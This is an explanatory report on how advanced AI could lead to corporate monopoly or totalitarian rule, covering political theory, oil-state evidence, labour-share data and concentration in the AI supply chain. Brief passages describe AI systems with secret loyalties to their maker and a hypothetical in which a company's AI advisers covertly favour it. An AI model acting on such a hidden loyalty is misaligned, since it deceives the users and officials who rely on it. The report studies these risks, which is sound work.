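# Corporate monopoly and totalitarian government as outcomes of advanced AI, and how to weigh them

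## What would count as corporate monopoly or totalitarian rule through AI?

Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and companies have needed staff. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of that work, the people who control it will depend less on everyone else. Writers who worry about this mostly have two outcomes in mind. In one, a single AI company dominates the economy and perhaps the government. In the other, the rulers of a state use AI to make themselves impossible to challenge and to intrude on their subjects' private lives. It matters exactly what each group fears, because people who fear the first outcome tend to look to governments for protection, and governments are what people who fear the second want protection from.

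### Power, and who really has it

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Their definition is a little wider than the passage they quote because it also covers actors who meet no resistance. For example, a company whose products shape what people know and want may never be resisted, but it still has power under their definition.

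Power concentration means that a small group gains the ability to get its way over everyone else without effective checks. A monopoly that faces such checks can have rather little power. A city's water company, for example, usually has no competitor, but a regulator sets its prices and a court can fine it.

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement then entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets a similar bar, with a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. A company that ran one country's economy for ten years and then lost control would meet neither standard, but those ten years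 could still be very bad. It therefore helps to treat permanence separately. It is usually called lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

Power also comes in several kinds, which Stead and Hobbs list as economic, political, military and epistemic (control over what people know and believe). For companies and states, the most important distinction is between economic dominance and political rule. A dominant firm can set prices and choose its customers, while a ruler can make rules that bind everyone in a territory and use force against those who break them. Many very rich companies are still subject to governments and pay their taxes. Economic dominance becomes political rule when the government depends on the company too heavily to refuse it, for instance because the company runs systems that the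 government cannot replace.

That point may come without any change in the constitution, so we also need to distinguish formal control from actual control. A parliament can keep its full legal right to pass any law while one supplier's AI drafts the bills, forecasts their effects and filters the news that members read. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) require an electoral democracy to have free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, open competition between parties, and elected officials who actually hold political power. By that standard, a country could count every vote honestly and still not be a democracy if the winners took their orders from a company.

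### The two outcomes and what they would replace

A corporate monopoly through AI exists when one company, or a few acting together, controls the AI that the economy depends on and faces no serious competitor. Under company rule, the company's leaders also hold political power in practice, whether or not a government formally remains.

Imagine a firm called Halden whose models do most of a country's design, accounting and programming. Its last rival closed two years ago. Halden doubles its prices and stops serving a newspaper that criticised it, and the newspaper folds within a month because nobody else sells what it needs. At this point Halden is a corporate monopoly. Parliament then considers a bill to split Halden into three. The company's head mentions to a minister that the systems that run pensions and ports might fail if the company were split, and the bill goes no further. If this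 happens every time Halden's interests are at stake, the company rules the country, even though the ministers remain in office.

A state is authoritarian if voters cannot remove its rulers in free elections and independent institutions cannot restrain them. It is totalitarian if it also tries to control private life, belief and association. Many military juntas have been authoritarian but not totalitarian, since they jailed their opponents but left most people alone so long as they kept out of politics. Stalin's Soviet Union was totalitarian because it intruded even on people who kept out of politics. The definition requires only that a state try to exert this control, because no regime so far has had the means to watch everybody all the time.

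In one hypothetical case, a president has postponed elections without setting a new date. AI systems read every message, listen through every phone and score each adult for loyalty. A teacher jokes about the president at dinner and is fired by the next morning. Her church loses its permit the same week because too many people with low scores attend it. No judge or police officer takes part in either decision.

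Both outcomes would replace a pluralistic order, in which several independent centres of power can check one another. In a pluralistic country, four AI companies might compete for business while the army buys from two of them. A court might order one of the four to hand over records, and the company would comply. A newspaper might use AI to go through the government's contracts, and the government would leave office if it lost the next election. The country need not be fair or well run. Pluralism can also hold at one level and fail at another. For example, several authoritarian states may keep each other in check abroad while nobody checks any of them at home.

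Two commonly discussed routes to unchecked control of a state are AI-enabled coups and democratic backsliding. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power, relying on AI in place of human supporters. In democratic backsliding, an elected government removes the checks on its own power step by step. 80,000 Hours points out that the line between advanced backsliding and a coup by a sitting leader is blurry and political. The route also doesn't determine whether a company or a government ends up in control, because the group behind a coup could be generals or a company's executives.

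### Where company and state run together

Corporate and government control overlap most clearly when a government owns the company. The ten largest companies by revenue in Fortune magazine's 2026 Global 500 include State Grid, Saudi Aramco and China National Petroleum, and governments own all or most of each. If a company like these controlled a country's AI, the term "corporate monopoly" would accurately describe its market position but obscure the government's control over it.

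Companies can also take on the work of states. The English East India Company collected taxes, kept an army and governed much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. An AI company that ran policing or benefits under contract would be starting to do the same, though the government would still be in charge as long as it could cancel the contract. One person could also control both the state and the company, if a president acquired the leading AI company or its founder became president.

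The invented scenario in 80,000 Hours' profile shows how hard it can be to classify a case as corporate or government rule. In 2029 a firm called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into one classified project under an Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which covertly favour Apex. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner could seize the council, but their executives see no need to. The two companies direct the government in practice, although the council is still formally a government body directing an industry.

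A workable test is which of the two, the head of the company or the head of the government, can dismiss the other, and whose instructions the AI systems follow when they disagree. In the Apex scenario, the company has this control. With a state-owned firm, the state normally does. If one person holds both posts, the test gives no answer because the two outcomes have become one. Such a case could easily appear under both headings, so anyone estimating the risks should count it only once.

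The distinction between corporate and government rule is still useful in the clearer cases because different checks apply to each. Competitors, customers and regulators restrain companies, while voters, courts and foreign powers restrain governments. A remedy for failures in one set of checks may do nothing for failures in the other.

### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The definition leaves out physical work, so a world with AGI might still need human plumbers and infantry for some time. A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable models of its time. Current examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

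Compute is the capacity used to train and run AI models, which in practice means data centres full of specialised chips. It matters for power because it limits how much work an owner can get out of a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall the copies once it has published them, so open weights put a capable model within reach of people whom the leading companies might refuse to serve. But open weights do not spread compute. Even if a small business has the same model as a giant company, the giant company can run a million copies of it at once.

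An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that follows when AI does the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and this loop can run much faster than human scientists work. It matters for the distribution of power because the first company to enter the loop might pull so far ahead that a rival only months behind could not catch up. Whether this would happen is an open question. 80,000 Hours takes the prospect seriously but says the process might also fizzle out and let the laggards catch up.

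These scenarios all assume that AI systems do roughly what their controllers want. Many researchers doubt that this will hold for very capable systems, and there is a large literature on the danger of AI itself escaping control. This report makes the assumption in order to focus on what people would do with obedient AI. But the assumption also makes seizing power look easier than it may be, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, someone who suspects that an AI might turn on them has a reason not to stage a coup with it.

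"Controllers" is an ambiguous word, though, because an obedient AI system may answer to its user, to the company that trained it, to the state that bought it or to a hacker who broke in. A system has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. A defence ministry might test such a system for a year, find it perfectly reliable and have no idea that it will side with the manufacturer at a critical moment. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives as a demonstration, and 80,000 Hours describes those as very basic and easy to detect. It doubts that detection will stay easy in practice, because auditors may not get enough access, and if one company is far ahead, nobody outside it may have AI good enough to find what it has hidden.

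### How power is spread today

As a baseline, 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, no country earns more than a quarter, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

Hadshar's first figure is still accurate. Walmart was the largest company when Hadshar wrote, but Amazon has since taken the top place in Fortune's ranking, which Walmart had held for twelve years. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $716.9 billion for 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives world output that year as $118.2 trillion, so Amazon's sales equal about 0.6% of it, the same share Hadshar calculated for Walmart.

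The 0.6% figure overstates Amazon's share of world output because it is based on sales. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value created at each stage of production, while a firm's sales include the value of everything it bought from others, as *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002), a release from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, explains. If Amazon buys a kettle for $15 and sells it for $20, its sales rise by $20 but it has added at most $5 of value. UNCTAD estimates a firm's value added as the sum of pay and benefits, depreciation and amortisation, and pre-tax profit. Amazon's results give no total for pay, but subtracting its cost of sales ($356.4 billion) from its revenue leaves about $360 billion, or 0.3% of world output. This figure is crude because it still includes services Amazon bought from others. Canback, in *Comparing Country and Company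 Size*, uses value-added estimates from the data firm Tellusant, by which Amazon would rank 63rd if it were a country, just above Finland. De Grauwe and Camerman (2003), in *Are multinationals really bigger than nations?*, made the same correction for an earlier generation of companies and found them surprisingly small beside many states.

Hadshar's ceiling for countries is now slightly too low. Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October forecasts, puts United States output this year at $32.64 trillion, about 25.5% of a world total just over $128 trillion. China's $21.55 trillion is about 17%. These shares use market exchange rates; adjusting for local prices would lower the American share and raise the Chinese one. On the rough value-added figure, Amazon would have to grow about sixtyfold to match China.

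A company's share of economic output can understate its power if it controls something everyone else needs, and AI hardware is far more concentrated than the economy as a whole. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. These companies work at different stages of the supply chain, in more than one country, and depend on one another, and no single owner controls the whole chain.

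The baseline for political power is much less reassuring. Nord and colleagues count 6 billion people, 74% of humanity, living in autocracies at the end of 2025. About 3.8 billion of them live in electoral autocracies, whose elections fall short of the democratic standard, and 2.3 billion in closed autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia. About 2.2 billion people live in democracies, but only 0.6 billion of them live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the executive effectively. Our World in Data, a research site that uses the same classification, reports that 3.9 billion people had democratic rights in 2016. Its largest example of the loss since then is India, with 1.4 billion people, so how that one country is classified greatly affects the total. The categories rest on ratings by scholars and country experts, and Nord and colleagues consider 21 countries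 too close to the dividing line to place with confidence. Their best estimate is 92 autocracies, but the number could be as low as 84 or as high as 105.

None of these figures measures how many people live under totalitarian rule. The autocracies range from Mexico, a borderline case, to North Korea. Most of the six billion people can still worship, marry and complain at home with little state interference.

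## Why does replacing human workers weaken checks on power?

Governments and companies depend on the work of people who can refuse to do it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order, employees can strike, and taxpayers can emigrate or revolt. These refusals restrain power even where elections and courts do not. A strike at the Gdańsk shipyard in 1980 spread across Poland and forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop the emigration. Companies face similar pressure on a smaller scale. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest.

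If AI can do their work, workers who refuse to do it have little leverage over their employer, whether that is a government or a company. Corporate monopoly and totalitarian rule share this loss of leverage as a cause, though they can look like opposite dangers. How much protection people would lose depends on why rulers make concessions to them, and political scientists disagree about that.

### Whose support a ruler needs

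One answer is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly half of it. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition might be a few dozen generals and police chiefs.

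Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone. A leader with $1 billion to spend could give 1,000 supporters $1 million each, and few of them would rather have a better road. If there were 10 million supporters, the same money would come to $100 each, and the road would probably please them more. Leaders who depend on many supporters therefore tend to spend more on public goods, whatever their character.

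The size of the coalition also affects how much a leader must pay members to stay loyal. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a chance of getting a place in the new coalition that is roughly the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate has a million, the chance is one in a thousand. Members will then stay loyal for fairly modest rewards, and the leader can keep the rest of the money.

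AI could shrink the coalition a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who needs the goodwill of 40 commanders today might need only five if software ran most of the police. Automation doesn't shrink a democratic leader's coalition as directly, because people who lose their jobs to machines can still vote. That coalition shrinks only if the leader can ignore the votes, which requires people or machines that will enforce the decision.

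In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ordinary people won the protection of the vote largely because elites feared revolt. They ask why nineteenth-century European elites gave votes to poorer people, who would predictably use them to tax the rich. If a bad harvest makes revolution possible this year, the elite can offer poor relief, but everyone knows that it can take the relief away next year, once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of relief believable, because they will then help to set next year's taxes. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said openly that he wanted reform to make revolution unnecessary.

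Other economists doubt that fear was the main reason. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians who had to please more people would spend less on patronage and more on things like clean water. If they are right, democracy might survive better without the threat of revolt than Acemoglu and Robinson's account suggests. And even if fear did win people the vote, elites might not be able to take it back easily once the fear had gone.

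### What oil money does to governments

Oil states are the closest test we have, because their governments can raise money without much work from most of their people. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and govern themselves worse than others, a pattern known as the resource curse. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended selectorate theory to this case in 2009. Closing newspapers and banning meetings can reduce tax revenue, because people also use free communication to do business, so a leader who relies on taxes risks losing much more than one with oil money.

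The statistical evidence for a political curse is mixed. Many oil-rich countries are autocracies, but a lot of them were autocracies before they produced oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries during that decade and began to collect the money themselves.

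If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI. A government that owns the AI or taxes it heavily could become less dependent on its citizens. If the companies keep the profits, their owners become independent instead, and the government may come to depend on those owners.

Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) applies the oil comparison to AI, using two cases from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small group around the president kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference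 to the threats that rulers face. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and had good reason to win over people who might otherwise have joined it.

Oman's history supports the idea that rulers share wealth when they fear revolt, but also shows that oil money doesn't always lead them to neglect their people. *The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons not to take much comfort from Oman: a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it passes, and AI surveillance might let governments spot nearly every serious threat early.

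Norway is the best-known counterexample. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. But when Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and an active press. This fits a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

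Norway is good evidence that a well-run democracy can keep control of sudden wealth. It is weaker evidence about a country whose people have stopped working, because oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

### From oil to AI

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who holds power. A state funded by workers' taxes gains when it builds schools, and a technology firm short of programmers gives them high salaries and free meals. Once AI does the work, neither kind of spending brings in money. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of interest in people the intelligence curse.

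*The Intelligence Curse* expects the effect of replacing workers with AI to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its economy, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to run their ministries and armies. The paper suggests watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

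*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that covers the economy, culture and the state. It distinguishes explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit control people have because institutions cannot run without them, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can lose control without anyone planning it. A firm might hand its purchasing decisions to AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might automate its benefits office because the machines are faster and make fewer mistakes. Each decision may be sensible, but together such decisions leave people with little influence.

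Kulveit and colleagues also warn that remedies can move the problem from one institution to another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a state that doesn't depend on them for revenue. They argue that this would give the state economic leverage over its people.

Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) gives the elite a more active role. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents his scenario as a worst case, not a forecast. He describes the path to it as "myopic step-by-step adaptation" and "not a conspiracy". But near the end of the path, owners and politicians who no longer need educated workers have a reason to undo the reforms of the twentieth century, including public schools, pensions and unemployment insurance, and they may deliberately do so.

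In his account, governments may also struggle to replace taxes on wages with taxes on AI. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes and household staff, and the government taxes these transactions at several points. If the family converts the factory to make robots, which then farm its land and clean its house, hardly any transactions remain to tax. Carvalho also expects that a government short of income tax would have to make a deal with the AI companies and give them a say in what it funds.

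The three accounts therefore differ in how much anyone has to intend the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, nobody needs to want it. Drago and Laine describe decision-makers who knowingly cut schools because schools are no longer a good investment, and who need no wish to dominate people. In Carvalho's scenario, most of the change happens without anyone intending it, and an elite then exploits the situation. Laws against plots and coups would do little about the unintended drift that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. If Carvalho is right about the last stage, voters and courts could still block the repeal of particular rights at an identifiable moment, provided they have kept enough power to do so.

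All three assume that AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, challenges this assumption of uninterrupted progress. The challenge is fair, since mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI long before they became powerless, and a collapse in consumer spending could hurt the companies that fund its development. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries compete with one another, so any that slows down may fall behind.

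### The return on schooling

A small model shows how the incentive changes. Suppose that a country earns $1,000 billion a year and that all of this is either wages or AI profits. Let *L* be the share that goes to wages. If the government taxes wages at a rate *w* and AI profits at a rate *a*, its revenue in billions is:

revenue = *w* × *L* × 1,000 + *a* × (1 − *L*) × 1,000

If both tax rates are 30%, the government collects $300 billion whatever the value of *L*. It can choose between two projects, each costing $5 billion a year. Better schools would raise everyone's wages by 5%, and more data centres would raise AI profits by 2%.

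| Billions of dollars a year | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 30% | Labour's share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| AI profits | 400 | 700 | 900 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Tax from AI profits | 120 | 210 | 270 |
| Extra tax from better schools | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Schools: gain after cost | +4.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Extra tax from data centres | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
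| Data centres: gain after cost | −2.6 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

When labour's share is 60%, the schools bring in $9 billion, well above their cost. They stop paying for themselves when the share falls below about 33%. At 10% they lose $3.5 billion a year, and a finance minister who looks only at revenue would build data centres instead. That choice would not require any ill will towards children, and the government is no poorer than before.

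The model leaves out some things that would make schooling look better. If AI made the economy six times larger, a 10% share would still be $600 billion in wages, and the schools would again bring in $9 billion, although that would be only 0.5% of the government's revenue instead of 3%. Schooling might also get cheaper, since teachers' pay is most of its cost and would presumably fall if wages in general fell to a sixth of their former level. Governments also build schools for reasons other than revenue, such as winning parents' votes.

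Workers' bargaining power falls more reliably than the return on schooling does. If labour's share of income is 60%, a month-long general strike would cost the government $15 billion in wage tax and much of its profit tax, because companies cannot operate without their staff. If the share is 10% and the machines can run unattended, the same strike would cost it $2.5 billion, less than 1% of its annual revenue.

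### People who keep power without working

Pensioners are a problem for any argument that political power depends on work. Most have stopped working and draw money from the state, yet politicians in rich democracies take care to protect their interests. British governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Selectorate theory explains this easily, because pensioners vote in large numbers and belong to the coalition that any government needs.

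This is evidence that votes can protect people who produce nothing the treasury can tax, but it is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. Pensioners live among working people, who include their children, expect to grow old themselves, and staff the army and the civil service. A government that cancelled elections in order to cut pensions would need those workers to cooperate. If it could automate the army and the civil service too, pensioners' votes would matter only if the government chose to count them.

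People can also do necessary work and still have little power. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work there. They have almost no political influence, because they cannot vote and the government can deport them and recruit others. So doing necessary work gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace and can refuse to work without being ruined. AI could weaken workers' bargaining position before it takes most of their jobs, because employers who can credibly threaten to replace them may not need to do so.

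Human labour might also stay scarce, because even AGI could do some jobs badly, such as repairing pipes or nursing the sick. If those jobs are essential, their wages could rise a lot as everything else becomes cheap. *The Intelligence Curse* considers teachers, whom most parents would want to be human, but argues that governments would have no incentive to fund schools even if parents wanted them. This is convincing for a government that no longer needs its people, but parents who still earn good wages or own shares could pay the teachers themselves.

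High wages during the transition wouldn't show whether workers will keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for people. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. On that path, workers would look most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power. But the model assumes that the number of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time, which the optimists dispute.

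People might also gain leverage by withholding their work from AI companies. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively over the right to train AI on their work. Individuals have little chance of getting a good price because information is easy to copy. A large coalition could do better, but its leverage would last only as long as AI companies needed new human-made material and couldn't get it elsewhere.

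### Labour's share so far

The share of American income that goes to workers fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An earlier release had reported a record low of 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025. By another measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two measures use different definitions, so the gap between them is not a further fall.

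Most of the decline in labour's share happened before modern AI. The Bureau's measure was 66.2% in late 1960, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says the share began falling in 2001, after a long period between 60% and 65%, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. This history undercuts the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, although that figure comes from a different dataset.

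Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to recent productivity gains. Knightley, of the bank ING, told S&P Global (2026) that AI had raised productivity and let many firms delay or reduce hiring. Gregory Daco, interviewed in Roytburg's *'I don't think there's a floor'* (2026), thinks that the productivity gains so far predate AI. In February, Barr saw little evidence that AI was driving up unemployment, according to investingLive.

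The Bureau's other figures support the sceptics' view, at least up to mid-2026. If AI were already replacing people across the economy, we would expect output per hour to grow unusually fast and total hours to fall. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, and hours worked rose slightly over the year to June. But the distribution of the gains changed over that year, as output per hour rose by 2.2% while hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1%.

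A share of 52.8% is also far above the 10% in the example. The share fell by one percentage point in the first half of 2026, which is fast by historical standards, but at that rate it would take more than twenty years to reach 10%. AI could speed up the decline a great deal, so the calculation is only a point of comparison.

Labour's share of income also might not reflect the change that matters most for political power. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1% of the country's workers. Replacing all of them with machines would barely change national wage figures, but a president who wanted to ignore an election would no longer need any soldier's consent.

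## Could one company come to dominate the AI economy?

If AI does most of the work, much of the income that workers used to earn will go to whoever owns the AI, so it matters a great deal whether one company owns it or fifty do. As of December 2026, several companies sell models of similar quality, and anyone can download one that is about three months behind the best. But several features of the industry favour a single winner. The one that could matter most is AI that speeds up AI research, which has only recently begun to show up in the data.

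### Why the industry might end up with one producer

Developing a frontier model is very expensive, while copying a finished one costs almost nothing. If keeping a model at the frontier costs $5 billion a year and serving each customer costs another $50, a company with 100 million customers spends $100 per customer, and a rival with 10 million spends $550. The larger company could charge $150 and earn $5 billion a year in profit, while the rival could not survive at any price. Economists call this a natural monopoly, because one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two.

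Real AI companies spend more to serve each customer than a firm that sells word processors, because every answer uses compute. If serving each customer cost $500 instead of $50, the total cost per customer would be $550 for the larger company and $1,000 for the smaller one, and the smaller company might survive by being better at something.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse these costs in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They describe fierce competition among developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market. There are economies of scope because one model can both draft contracts and write software, so its owner can spread the cost over many industries. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, with a small advantage bringing in customers and money, which the leader uses to build a larger advantage, until the other companies give up. They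 also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production.

Scarce inputs make the market more likely to tip towards one company. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) point to training compute, the shortage of good data and competition for talented staff. They add that most people want one assistant for everything, which keeps better specialist models from finding customers. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which sells software for routing questions between models, so they have a commercial interest in arguing against large general models.

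Users' corrections and complaints can also help a company improve its model by showing where it fails. A US federal judge found in 2024 that Google's huge volume of queries had helped it maintain its search monopoly in this way. The effect looks weaker for AI models so far. Business customers can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code, and Anthropic and Google have caught up with OpenAI despite its head start in users.

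Google is the clearest case of vertical integration. It designs its own AI chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and phone software. This can lower costs, but it also lets a company deny competitors the inputs they need, which economists call foreclosure. In a chip shortage, for example, a cloud company could reserve its best machines for its own model and make a rival developer wait.

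In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers the possibility that a company with a large enough lead might even stop selling its best model. It could design drugs itself, for example, instead of charging a drug company for access. It would then compete with its former customers in one industry after another, using a model that none of them could buy.

### What a three-month lead could become

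According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI capabilities for the last couple of years. Customers barely notice such a gap. But if AI makes AI research much faster, a lead of a few months will amount to far more progress.

Suppose that two companies are three months apart and that progress becomes ten times faster, first at the leader and three months later at the follower. The follower still reaches every milestone three months after the leader, but the gap now equals 30 months of progress at the old rate. This would be like competing against the best models of December 2026 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the newest models 30 months earlier.

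The gap takes three months to open. In that time the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress and the follower makes three, so the original gap of three grows to 3 + 30 − 3 = 30. What happens afterwards depends on whether the follower speeds up too and how long the fast progress lasts:

| Months since the leader sped up | Follower speeds up three months later | Follower never speeds up | Each company's speed-up lasts six months |
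|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 57 | 30 |
| 9 | 30 | 84 | 3 |
| 12 | 30 | 111 | 3 |

*Size of the gap, in months of progress at the old rate.*

All of these figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and a developer can train its model on the answers of a better one. If copying cut the delay from three months to one, the steady gap would be 10 months instead of 30. Theft could close the gap at once, because a trained model is a set of files. The thief would still need enough compute to run the model at scale, and would fall behind again unless it could keep up the research or steal the next version.

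The first two scenarios also leave out diminishing returns. Discoveries usually get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so a tenfold speed-up might not last. In the last column, the follower goes through the same burst of progress and is back to three months behind by the ninth month. Diminishing returns can also make a lead less useful. A model 30 months ahead might design only slightly better aircraft, because air resistance limits what any designer can do.

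A company that used a temporary lead well could still turn it into a lasting monopoly. In the last column, the leader is 30 months ahead for only three months. That may be long enough to sign exclusive contracts or buy up scarce compute, but not to build a chip factory, which takes years.

### How concentrated is each stage of production?

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results:

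HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

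Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, using the figures available in July 2026:

| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
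| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises steeply along the supply chain from AI models back towards raw materials. The concentration scores tend to be slightly too low, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers whose shares the sources report only as a group. The sources also vary in quality, and Akimitsu gives each figure a confidence rating.

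The score for models is the least convincing because it relies on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to switch between models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy straight from Anthropic or OpenAI. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July, which is surely not their share of all AI use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives a different impression, describing competition spreading beyond "the OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". If those two companies each took 40% of the money spent on models, the HHI would be at least 3,200.

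The index also treats companies as independent when they may not be. Amazon and Google, two of the three largest cloud companies, both own stakes in Anthropic, and Google also competes with Anthropic. If these companies began to act together, market shares alone wouldn't show it.

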